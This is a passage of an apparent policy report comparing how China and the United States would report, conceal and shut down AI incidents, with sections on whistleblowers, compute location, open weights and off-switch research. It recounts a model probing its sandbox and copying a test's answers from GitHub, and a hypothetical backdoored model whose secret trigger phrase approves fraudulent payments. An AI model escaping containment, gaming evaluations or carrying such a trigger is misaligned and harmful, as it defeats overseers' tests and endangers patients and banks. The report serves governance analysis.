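New York's law has a better trigger for its 72-hour deadline. IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, explains that the clock starts when a developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the company cannot delay the deadline by declining to reach a conclusion. New York also requires large developers to submit summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. An escape like the hypothetical one would begin during internal use. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the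 final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as another state with such a law.

### Who reads the reports

None of these reports goes to the public. The Chinese measures don't mention publication, and they send incidents involving state secrets through a separate channel. California and New York exempt the reports from their public records laws. Officials who receive the reports may share them with other parts of government, but in California they must first give strong weight to trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.

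California's first annual summary of incidents is due to the legislature on 1 January 2027, according to the state's official listing, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary will combine and anonymise the incidents, but so few companies build frontier models that officials may have to leave out almost all specifics to avoid identifying a company. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that California's choices in carrying out the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. One such choice is how much detail to include in this summary.

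Secrecy also weakens enforcement, since outsiders can only complain about a missing document if it was supposed to be public. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies and follow them. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that OpenAI had released new models without risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. Nobody outside the Office of Emergency Services could notice a missing incident report in the same way. SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents, and the Chinese measures encourage individuals to do so and set up a hotline, but an outsider would first need to know about the incident.

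Securities law is the main exception. Companies listed on American exchanges must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors, unless the attorney general asks for a delay for national security or public safety reasons. China has a partial equivalent. The developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and must promptly tell investors there about anything likely to move their share price, but state secrets law could still stop them from announcing an incident.

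### How China controls the story

China's revised state secrets law of 2024 covers defence, diplomacy, science and technology, criminal investigations and the economy. Officials could classify almost any serious AI incident under one of those headings. The revision also added "work secrets", which are not state secrets but whose release could harm an agency's work. An official who is unsure whether an incident may be discussed therefore has good reason to keep quiet.

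Chinese criminal law punishes leaking state secrets to foreigners more heavily than leaking them at home. Someone who discloses a state secret inside China normally faces up to three years in prison, or seven in very serious cases. Someone who gives one to a foreign organisation faces five to ten years, and can get life. An engineer with the logs of an escaped AI agent would take a much greater legal risk by sending them to a British testing institute than by showing them to a Chinese journalist.

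Under a separate offence in China, anyone who invents a false report of a disaster, epidemic or other danger and spreads it online can go to prison for up to three years, or up to seven if the consequences are serious. In lesser cases, the police can detain people for several days without a trial. Truth is formally a defence, but an engineer who posted that an AI agent had escaped his company's control would have to prove it with the company's logs, and publishing those could also be a crime. In January 2020 the Supreme People's Court posted an article on its social media account criticising how police had treated people accused of spreading rumours in Wuhan.

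In China, censors do most of the routine work of concealing incidents, as they did after the Wenzhou train crash and the Tianjin explosions. The country's Emergency Response Law requires governments to publish timely and accurate information about emergencies, and it promises support for news reporting. But it lets the government handling the emergency decide what to publish, and that government may have caused the problem.

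Censorship also makes it harder for the leaders who order it to learn about incidents. Newspapers and online complaints are among the few ways Beijing can learn what provincial officials have left out of their reports. The more thoroughly the state hides incidents from the public, the more it depends on internal reports from people who fear punishment.

### Leaks, lawsuits and whistleblowers in America

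The American government has much less power over publication than China's does. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Newspapers are far better protected than their sources, because prosecutors can still charge a person who leaks a classified document.

Lawsuits can force companies to disclose documents. In California's case against OpenAI, the state's lawyers can demand internal messages and question employees under oath. That takes months or years, and judges often let companies keep sensitive material sealed. Many cases also settle before trial. Members of Congress can ask questions sooner. By mid-August 2026, 29 members of the House had written to OpenAI about its escaped agents, and 22 had written to Anthropic. Companies don't have to answer these letters, and usually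 only a committee majority can issue a subpoena.

Whistleblower law is patchy. SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who report dangers, but Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reported that late amendments narrowed coverage essentially to staff whose job is to assess or manage safety risks. A data-centre technician who noticed an unexplained process on a rack of chips would have to rely on more general employment laws. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies other gaps. The law does not protect outside evaluators from retaliation, and it treats a risk as catastrophic only if it could cause more than fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Companies also need not tell the state about a specific and substantial danger of that kind before it becomes an incident.

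Contracts can also keep employees from speaking out. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and threatened to take away shares they had already earned if they refused. The law had not stopped this practice, but after the news site Vox published the leaked terms, OpenAI dropped them and released former employees from the agreements.

### When hiding pays

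A simple model shows how these rules affect a decision to hide an incident. Let D be a person's loss from disclosing the incident, H their loss if they hide it and somebody finds out, and p the chance of discovery. Someone who cares only about these losses will hide the incident when p × H is less than D.

The numbers below are invented for illustration. Dismissal and prosecution would lose a Chinese city official 100 points, and disclosure loses him 30 because a recorded incident would probably end his hopes of promotion. For an American company, disclosure costs $500 million in delayed products and lost customers, and a failed cover-up costs $2 billion in lawsuits and cancelled contracts.

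| Decision-maker | D | H | p | p × H | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese official, agent stopped in time | 30 points | 100 points | 11% | 11 points | Hide |
| Chinese official, blackout | 30 points | 100 points | 95% | 95 points | Disclose |
| American company, twelve insiders | $500m | $2bn | 46% | $920m | Disclose |
| American company, three insiders | $500m | $2bn | 14% | $285m | Hide |

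Except in the blackout, p depends on how many people know and how likely each is to talk. If twelve engineers know and each has a 5 per cent chance of talking, the chance that at least one talks is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent. With three engineers it falls to 14 per cent. The Chinese case also has twelve engineers, but each has only a 1 per cent chance of talking because the penalties are much worse, so the chance that at least one talks is 11 per cent.

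Harsher punishment does little when discovery is unlikely. Doubling the official's penalty to 200 points raises his expected loss from hiding the incident to 22 points, still below the 30 he loses by disclosing it. Cutting the loss from disclosure to 10 points is just enough to make him report. The leniency clause in China's reporting measures is therefore a better idea than their heavier penalties. But the clause only protects a network operator and its staff from the regulator. It doesn't protect an official from an angry superior in the provincial Party committee, who accounts for most of the 30 points.

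American fines give a large company little reason to report an incident. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation would add about $460,000 to the twelve-insider company's $920 million, and New York's maximum of $3 million for a repeated violation makes no practical difference either. A large company that reports does so mainly because it expects leaks, lawsuits and trouble with its customers.

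Uber's concealment of a data breach shows how such a decision can go wrong. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million of its users and drivers. The company paid them $100,000 to delete the data and kept the breach secret. A new chief executive, who had no reason to protect the secret, disclosed it a year later. Uber paid $148 million to settle with the states, and in 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief of obstruction. Because he could go to prison and the company could not, he had reason to judge the risk differently from his employer.

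The model is incomplete, partly because not everyone reasons this way. The doctors who first raised the alarm over SARS and COVID-19 suffered greatly for it and gained nothing. Others stay silent only because they have not yet realised that anything serious has happened. The model also treats disclosure as a single act, although the consequences of hiding an incident depend on who it is hidden from. A Chinese ministry might be punished severely for hiding a fault from Xi but not at all for hiding it from foreign governments, which have no power over it beyond making diplomatic complaints.

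### Kimi K3 and the answers on GitHub

The best-known escape by a Chinese model in 2026, that of Moonshot's Kimi K3, tested Beijing's tolerance for embarrassment rather than its readiness to disclose. According to Insurance Journal (2026), an American company, Frontier Security, ran the test in which it escaped by itself, using free software from Britain's AI Security Institute, so the model did not escape from a British government laboratory. The software puts a model in a sandbox, a closed environment that should keep it off the internet.

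Kimi K3 probed the sandbox's network and found most websites blocked, but GitHub was on a list of sites permitted for software updates. The model used an ordinary command to copy the test's own code from GitHub and read the answers, without attacking anyone. Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, told Bloomberg that Kimi K3 lacked guardrails and was therefore "a very good hacking model" (*China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns*, The Straits Times, 2026). The British institute called the company's account inaccurate and irresponsible and blamed the way Frontier Security had set up the software. Frontier Security replied that it had used the default settings.

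Moonshot had nothing to hide, because the test took place abroad on a model whose weights were already public. *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026), by the National Business Daily (每日经济新闻), reports that the company declined the newspaper's request for comment. Two weeks earlier, Moonshot had disclosed a related problem in its technical report on Kimi K3. In early experiments, agents' unexpected actions had repeatedly crashed the operating system, so the company had moved the agents into more strongly isolated virtual machines. Admitting such problems in an engineering paper does a company very little harm and lets it show how it fixed them.

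Chinese commercial media covered the escape openly within a day, sometimes as a joke. *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (衡宇, 2026), published by the technology outlet QbitAI, compared the model to a star pupil sneaking a look at the answers. The National Business Daily quoted a former Hugging Face manager who wanted independent auditors to check AI companies, and also reported the American lawmakers' letters to OpenAI and Anthropic. If Chinese regulators asked Moonshot similar questions, they apparently did so in private.

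The coverage also flattered China. British and American testers had found that Kimi K3 was much weaker at cyberattacks than the best American models, and the National Business Daily put that in its headline. *Kimi K3“越狱”，偷偷去GitHub“抄答案”！是模型失控还是测试漏洞？* (网易, 2026), on the NetEase portal, instead claimed in its headline that Chinese AI was far safer on cybersecurity than American AI. But weakness at cyberattacks doesn't show that a model would refuse to attempt them, and Kimi K3 had attempted attacks in the testers' trials.

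Censors had little reason to step in, since nobody was hurt, no Chinese official was to blame and American companies had done worse. The case is therefore weak evidence of how open China would be if an AI agent caused a blackout across Hebei.

### The OpenAI dismissals

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that all three disputed this. Korbak understood the objection to be about how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator that had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking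 out".

The public evidence does not show who is right. A company that holds model weights and details of security flaws needs rules about what its staff can share, and safety researchers can break those rules like anyone else. OpenAI had also let METR examine the break-in and publish what it found, which a company trying to hide the break-in would be unlikely to do.

The effect of the dismissals on other employees does not depend on whether the company had good reasons for them. The three researchers wrote that messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Suppose the chance that each of the twelve insiders in the model talks falls from 5 per cent to 2. The chance that anyone talks then falls from 46 per cent to about 22, and the expected cost of hiding drops to roughly $430 million, below the $500 million cost of disclosure. The company would then save money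 by hiding the next incident.

California's whistleblower clause would probably not help someone in Korbak's position. It protects safety staff who take their concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, and METR is none of these.

### The Minab school strike

During the American and Israeli war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Nobody could hide the deaths, but their cause is disputed. American forces were choosing targets with Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

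Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web reported Amodei as saying that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. Each of these accounts suits the person giving it, since officials can blame software and companies can blame people. Amodei's answer is consistent with the California court's finding that Anthropic cannot see into a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, which means the developer best placed to diagnose a fault in Claude may never learn of it.

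The model explains the silence fairly well. The usual American pressures to disclose hardly apply, because federal law bars most claims over combat and over injuries abroad, and the evidence is classified. The Pentagon has sometimes been more open. It admitted within three weeks that a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 had killed ten civilians, after a New York Times investigation contradicted its first account. It published a long, redacted report on its 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, about seven months later. Both disclosures followed strong outside evidence. Reporters can identify a wrecked building from satellite images, but they need the military's own logs to reconstruct what a targeting system recommended to an officer.

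The secrecy around Minab is closer to what China would do than anything American companies did in 2026. If an AI incident happened in either country's armed forces, the public would probably learn about the damage long before it learned of the AI's role.

### The December cryptography findings

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had separately found, during tests at each company, mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they had told the American government first and would not publish their methods or name the algorithms. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said that the newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected. Both companies brought forward their move to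 those standards to the first half of 2027.

The order in which people learned of the discovery matters as much as its content. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up the same change. The Record reported that Washington had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which could therefore confirm that the discovery was new and valid. Everyone else, including the Chinese government and Bitcoin holders, found out at the same time, and the price of Bitcoin fell sharply.

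Publishing an attack before anyone can replace the weak algorithms would help criminals and spies, which is a good reason to withhold the details. But outsiders cannot check the reassurance that came with the announcement, and an adversary has little reason to accept it. A careful official at China's Ministry of State Security would have to consider that the NSA might have been able to read some Chinese communications before the announcement and might still be able to.

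Neither company could count on keeping the secret, because a rival had found the same thing and others might soon follow. The chance of discovery was therefore high, so the model predicts disclosure, but it does not predict who would be told first. The companies chose to tell Washington first, though no law plainly required it. A Chinese developer with the same result would have less choice. The 2021 rules on software flaws would probably require it to tell the industry ministry within two days if the weakness affected its own products, and would restrict what it could tell foreigners. In both countries the home government would know first and the rival government last. Whether treaties on notifying other states could change that is a separate question.

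## Whether either state could switch its AI off

After officials learn of an incident and settle who is in charge, someone still has to stop the AI. "Switching off" an AI could mean any of four orders, which go to different people and fail for different reasons. Neither China nor the United States could carry out all four.

### Four kinds of shutdown

In either country, an order to switch off an AI system can work only if someone knows where the system runs, someone is willing to obey the order, that person has a working technical means to carry it out, and no copy is out of reach.

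| Order | Where the system is | Who must act | Technical means | What may be out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a training run | Usually one or a few very large sites | The developer or its cloud host | End the job, which takes minutes | Saved checkpoints, from which the run could resume |
| Stop serving a model | Every data centre that hosts it | The developer and each host | Refuse customers' requests | Copies that customers run themselves |
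| Cut power or network to a data centre | One known building | The operator, the power supplier or the network carrier | Disconnect the building and stop its backup generators | Copies in any other building |
| Recall or delete weights | Every disk that holds them | Everyone with a copy | Delete the files | Nearly always something, once a developer has published them |

Training is much easier to stop than inference, the running of a finished model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, but that a single cluster of only a few can then run it. A government that knew every large site could halt every large training run and still miss thousands of places where a finished model was running. Barnett's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI,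 but one needn't share that goal to accept this point about hardware.

An order to delete a model is the hardest kind to check. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem. A minister who orders a domestic company to delete a model has to take the company's word for it, although the usual worry is that one country couldn't prove deletion to another.

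Cutting power to a data centre could disrupt many unrelated customers, because most AI compute probably doesn't go to the frontier laboratories, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing. Many data centres also have diesel generators with fuel for a day or more, so someone would have to go inside to shut them off. No order could reverse what a model had already done, such as sending payments or installing ordinary software on a victim's computer.

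### Where China's AI runs

China had 2.4 million PFLOPS of AI computing capacity at the end of June 2026 by official count, about 50 per cent more than six months earlier (Internet Info Agency, 2026). One PFLOPS is a thousand trillion calculations a second. Nearly 90 per cent of this capacity was in the eight hubs of "East Data, West Computing", a state programme that moves computing from the crowded coast to inland regions with cheap land and electricity. This share makes China's compute look more concentrated than it is, because each hub is a whole region, such as the Yangtze delta.

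The government is also connecting these centres into a national computing network, so that a job submitted in one province can run in another. A platform at the Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen monitors about 72 per cent of the country's AI capacity (Wang and Wu, 2026, *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network*). It shows where that capacity is and how busy it is. This would be very useful after an incident, but how busy a cluster is doesn't reveal which model is running on it. The platform also has to keep up with construction. CGTN (2026) put the national total at 1.88 million PFLOPS in March, so it grew by more than a quarter in the following three months.

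Ownership of China's data centres is mixed. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 1,000 data centres under over 60 operators, with 24 gigawatts of capacity in total. The state telecoms carriers own about a third. ByteDance, a private company, occupies about a fifth and rents nearly all of it. These figures are uncertain, since published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of fifteen. State-owned companies run the electricity grid, but not all of them answer directly to Beijing. The regional government owns the one that supplies western Inner Mongolia.

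Many smaller Chinese centres are underused. *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026), a Chinese business commentary, relays an estimate that the country's 500-odd AI computing centres use about 30 per cent of their capacity on average, with nearly 400 more planned or under construction. It attributes the problem to how officials are judged, since local governments report investment and the number of racks to their superiors, while companies care about the cost of running a model. Even towns and counties now compete for data centres, according to *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026). Beijing had noticed the problem by July 2025, when Reuters reported that the state planner was assessing the whole sector and that the industry ministry was working with the three state carriers to connect the centres and sell their surplus computing power (Malay Mail, 2025).

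The best Chinese developers are short of good chips and rent them abroad. Everlyn and colleagues expect the overseas data-centre capacity leased by China's largest technology companies to double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly four gigawatts. That figure excludes hundreds of thousands of chips that these companies rent from Western cloud companies. According to 赛格大道, Malaysia's Johor state has attracted $49 billion of investment in computing, a third of it with Chinese backing.

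### Where American AI runs

By the same SemiAnalysis count, the United States will have about 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by the end of 2026, more than twice China's total. Ownership of the AI part is far more concentrated. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

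Most frontier developers either rent computing power from the companies that own the data centers or are subsidiaries of those companies. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips and Anthropic about 1.2 million, mostly through Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. It isn't always obvious which owner an official would have to contact. For example, Colossus 1 in Memphis belongs to SpaceXAI, a direct competitor of Anthropic, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user.

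The sites are also too big to hide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites worldwide, found with satellite images and permits, that hold an estimated 44 per cent of global AI compute. China has less of this concentrated hardware. Huawei's centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the largest site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

American data centres are starting to generate their own electricity, which would weaken any order that went through a power utility. *Bypassing the Grid* (Thomas) identified 59 projects that plan about 90 gigawatts of on-site power. Only about two gigawatts were running in mid-2026, three-quarters of them at the two Colossus sites. That is under 4 per cent of American capacity, so this is mainly a future problem. But *Giant data centers* (Uptime Intelligence, 2026) notes that the largest new proposals are still for fully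 off-grid sites. A 2025 Texas law lets the state's grid operator disconnect any large user above 75 megawatts when the grid is under stress. Reporters call it a "kill switch" law, but it deals with electricity shortages, and a site with its own gas turbines could keep running.

### A compromised model in hospitals and banks

Suppose an AI company sells an assistant that reads scans and patient notes for 400 hospitals and checks payments for 60 banks. Criminals have paid an employee to tamper with the latest version during training. When a document contains a phrase that only they know, the model approves a fraudulent payment or misstates a drug dose. Then a bank notices payments it can't explain.

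The Chinese and American cases differ only in how the company releases its models. The Chinese company published the weights three weeks ago, as its leading competitors usually do, and 100 of the 400 hospitals run their own copies. The American company keeps its weights secret and serves all its customers through three cloud companies. The times below are guesses.

| Time | China | United States |
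|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The bank calls the developer | The bank calls the developer |
| 10:00 | The bank has reported to its regulator | The bank warns other banks, and has until the next evening to tell its regulator |
| 12:00 | The developer confirms tampering and tells the CAC | The developer confirms tampering, and its executives argue about what to do |
| 13:00 | The developer asks officials whether it may stop a service that hospitals use | The developer withdraws the new version from all customers |
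| 15:00 | Senior officials order it to stop; the clouds comply within the hour | The three clouds confirm that no copy is answering requests |
| 21:00 | Health officials have telephoned the 100 hospitals with their own copies and reached 70 | Most customers are back on the previous version |
| Wednesday, 9:00 | 30 hospitals, and unknown users elsewhere, may still be running it | All known copies are off, and lawyers are at work |

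The response in the American column is faster because one company made the decision, with little involvement from Washington. Anthropic acted just as quickly in June 2026, but it was under an order. If the company's executives in this case decided that the evidence was thin and kept selling, officials would have to find a statute that covered a domestic service, and might end up in court. They would probably do better to call the three cloud companies, which could refuse to host the model and have their own reputations to protect.

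The Chinese government could force a reluctant developer to stop much more easily than the US government could. Its problem in the scenario comes at 13:00, when a company that wants to stop waits for permission, and an official who could give it waits for someone more senior. This two-hour delay is speculative, though hospitals in Wuhan waited for approval in much the same way.

State ownership would make part of a Chinese shutdown easier. Wang and Wu describe a radiologist in Jingzhou, Hubei, who gets a preliminary reading of a scan from an AI system in under ten seconds. To make services like this fast, the provincial arm of China Mobile, a state carrier, has built or is building 27 municipal data centres and 42 computing nodes. If the compromised model ran on all of those machines, officials could reach them all with one call to the carrier. Cutting their power or network would be a mistake,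 because it would also shut down whatever else Hubei runs there.

American developers can't remotely switch off every copy of their closed models, because some customers insist on running them inside their own sealed systems, as the Pentagon does with Claude. American hospitals can also download open models, including Chinese ones. If the compromised model were Chinese, officials in Washington would have to call the organizations running it, as officials in Beijing would, but they could not order its developer to help.

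Both governments would be better off replacing the model than stopping it. Customers can return to the previous version within hours if it predates the tampering and the developer has kept it running and can show that it is clean. This depends on preparation and hardly at all on the political system.

### What stopping would cost

When an AI data centre is shut down, its customers lose far more than its owner. Thomas puts the revenue of an AI data centre at $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt, so a one-gigawatt site would lose about $30 million in a day. The harm to customers could resemble the outage of July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but repairs took days. Hospitals postponed operations, and the insurer Parametrix estimated direct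 losses of $5.4 billion for the largest American companies, with health care and banking hit hardest. An official who ordered an AI shutdown would be choosing to cause similar disruption.

Officials would also have to decide before they were sure the model was compromised. Stopping it is worthwhile when q × L is greater than C, where q is the probability that it is compromised, L is the loss for each hour a compromised model keeps running, and C is the cost of each hour without it. With invented figures of $50 million for L and $10 million for C, officials should stop the model once they think q is above 20 per cent, which might take them until noon to conclude. If hospitals and banks can fall back on an older version or their own staff, C might drop to $1 million and the threshold to 2 per cent, so officials could act on the first telephone call.

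Switching AI off is becoming more disruptive in both countries as they come to depend on it, and in China that dependence is partly government policy. In *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), China's State Council set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Barnett lists this kind of dependence among the ways a government could lose the ability to restrain AI without ever deciding to. If hospitals stopped training staff to work without AI assistants, for example, every later shutdown would be more disruptive.

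The disruption a shutdown causes also biases leaders' choice of what to stop. Stopping a training run inconveniences a few hundred engineers and the public doesn't notice, while stopping a service that hospitals use makes the evening news. I expect leaders in either country to halt new training early and publicly, even when the danger comes from a model already in use.

### Does China's centralisation help?

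China's legal reach and state ownership are advantages in a shutdown, but they help much more with some orders than with others. People who expect China to manage a shutdown better than the United States usually cite these two advantages.

State ownership helps China most with cutting power. A Chinese commander could order a state carrier, a state grid company or a local government to disconnect a building, and nobody would ask a judge to intervene. In the United States, the building, the servers and increasingly the power plant are private property. State ownership gives China much less control over what runs inside the building, though. A carrier that rents data halls to ByteDance can cut their power, but it needs ByteDance's engineers to identify which servers hold which model.

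China and the United States are about equally able to stop training runs. Each has perhaps a dozen companies that matter, and most would stop if asked firmly after a disaster. Renting chips in Malaysia makes little difference as long as the Chinese company cooperates, because its engineers can end the run from China. If the company didn't cooperate, the Chinese government couldn't send anyone to the data center. If the chips were rented from an American cloud company, the US government could have them switched off more easily than the Chinese government could.

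Local data centres are a bigger weakness in China when officials don't know where a system is running. If a county investment company owns a centre and most of its racks are idle, the managers are keen to find tenants and may not ask many questions. An AI agent with stolen accounts could run on the idle chips. These centres would also be the least disruptive to close, since they have so few customers, but county officials who have reported them as achievements would be an obstacle. Linking the centres to the national network would help, and China seems further along with this than the United States, where companies know their own capacity in detail but the government has no comparable live view.

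The United States is better placed to stop a model already in service. Its strongest models run on the computers of a few large companies, which can find every hosted copy in their own records. This concentration gives American officials much of the control that state ownership is supposed to give Chinese officials. But American officials depend on the companies' goodwill, at least until a court or Congress requires the companies to cooperate.

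### Models that nobody can recall

Open weights are the main reason to doubt that China could switch its AI off. Jiang Yi, spokesman for the state planning agency, said in July 2026 that people had downloaded Chinese models more than 10 billion times. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had passed 600 million downloads by late 2025, according to China Daily (2025), and developers had built more than 170,000 other models from it. If Qwen had a hidden flaw, some of those models would inherit it under different names, and their users might not know that a warning about Qwen applied to them.

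Download counts overstate the number of working copies because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly. Size also limits how many copies can run. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, too many for an ordinary hospital's computers. The largest open models mostly run at cloud companies and well-funded laboratories, which officials could contact one by one, but smaller models built from them run almost anywhere.

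After an incident, Beijing could order Chinese websites to remove a model and forbid Chinese companies to use it, but copies abroad would remain in use. The State Council's "AI+" policy promotes open-source AI as a national strength, and that strategy has made a full recall impossible. China's leaders would probably ban the next release instead, and developers would lose the choice of whether to publish.

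American developers could lose the same ability if someone stole a closed model's weights, since they could not recall stolen copies any more than published ones. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, therefore urges governments to strengthen the protection of weights before any emergency.

### Research on off-switches

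Several groups have worked out what a deliberate off-switch would require. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rated about three dozen measures for technical readiness. Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and restricting what a data centre can do scored high, which means only that they face no technological hurdle. Chips that report their location or enforce limits on their use scored low, as did software monitoring and any control over consumer computers. Most of the plans they examined rely on at least some low-scoring measures.

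*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes building limits into the hardware, as a "pause button" that works before a dangerous model exists. This would not help the hospitals and banks, whose model is already trained. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) leaves open what an off-switch would look like if dangerous AI could run on consumer hardware. For a model able to spread by itself, Barnett cites RAND research on measures as drastic as high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global internet, and doubts that even these would be enough.

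The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out levels of warning, from scattered findings up to a fundamental failure of control. Its fourth level includes measurable harm, which the tampered model would reach on the first morning. A government could agree on a scale like this with each developer in advance, so that each level triggered a set order and nobody had to ask permission at 13:00. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants playing the president's senior security advisers faced a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and finding out who was responsible emerged as a key need. Knowing who was responsible matters for diplomacy and retaliation, but much less for the hospitals, because the right order is the same whoever paid the employee.

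Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has proposed giving the State Council explicit authority to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI systems, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. Zhou wants strict conditions to prevent abuse of this power, and concedes that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law yet. An expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, went further in November 2025, calling for international emergency protocols that could suspend risky experiments and halt a model's deployment. The conference's official summaries barely mentioned AI. In July 2026 Jiang said that the planning agency would speed up work on the AI law, and spoke of balancing development with security.

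## Whether consolidation in one country would speed up the race

If a government switched off its own AI after an incident, the other country's AI would keep running. American and Chinese developers are only months apart, so leaders who took over their own laboratories would worry about how soon the rival could pull ahead, and the rival's leaders would wonder what the takeover was for. Fear of falling behind pushes rivals to move faster and spend less on safety. Consolidation in one country could increase that pressure on the other, but it could also relieve it.

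### Four combinations

With two countries there are four cases, and consolidation is asymmetric in the two middle rows.

| Who consolidates | What it might look like | When it is most likely |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Both governments add reporting rules, and companies still choose what to train and release | After a near miss that never becomes public |
| Only China | Beijing approves every large training run, while American companies carry on as before | After a disaster inside China, such as the Hebei blackout |
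| Only the United States | Congress requires a licence for each frontier model or funds one national project, while Chinese companies keep publishing weights | After a disaster inside the United States |
| Both | Each government controls its own laboratories | After an attack that harms both countries, or during a crisis between them |

One-sided consolidation is more likely to happen in China, because Beijing can tighten its control within days, while Washington needs Congress for any lasting change. Consolidation would probably cause more alarm abroad if it happened in the United States, which has the strongest models.

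A government that takes control of its laboratories may want to slow them down, speed them up or only monitor them, and its leaders may change their minds a month later. Foreign officials would see much the same thing whatever the aim.

### From consolidation to danger in four steps

The worry about one-sided consolidation rests on four claims:

1. A government cannot take much more control of its frontier AI without its rival noticing.
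2. The rival's leaders will see the change as preparation for gaining an advantage.
3. They will respond by speeding up their own country's AI development.
4. Faster development will leave less time and money for safety, and so make a disaster more likely.

All four are plausible, but the claim that alarm leads to speed is the weakest.

### Whether the rival would notice

A state project to build much stronger AI would be hard to hide. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop human-level AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) object in *Superintelligence Strategy* that satellites would easily spot the desert compound it would need. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that electricity use, supply chains and researchers' movements would also reveal such a project.

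Milder consolidation would leave fewer traces. A Chinese order requiring companies to get approval for large training runs might be recorded only in the minutes of a meeting, and the US government has kept its review framework secret even from smaller American developers. Foreign intelligence services would probably notice side effects, such as a late release or well-known researchers who stop travelling, but they would not know the cause.

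### How each side reads the other

Events in September 2026 showed that the two countries distrust each other. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down. It also urged Washington to end sales of powerful chips and chipmaking machines to Chinese buyers, and to act against smugglers and Chinese companies' remote use of computing power abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his prediction that these steps would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

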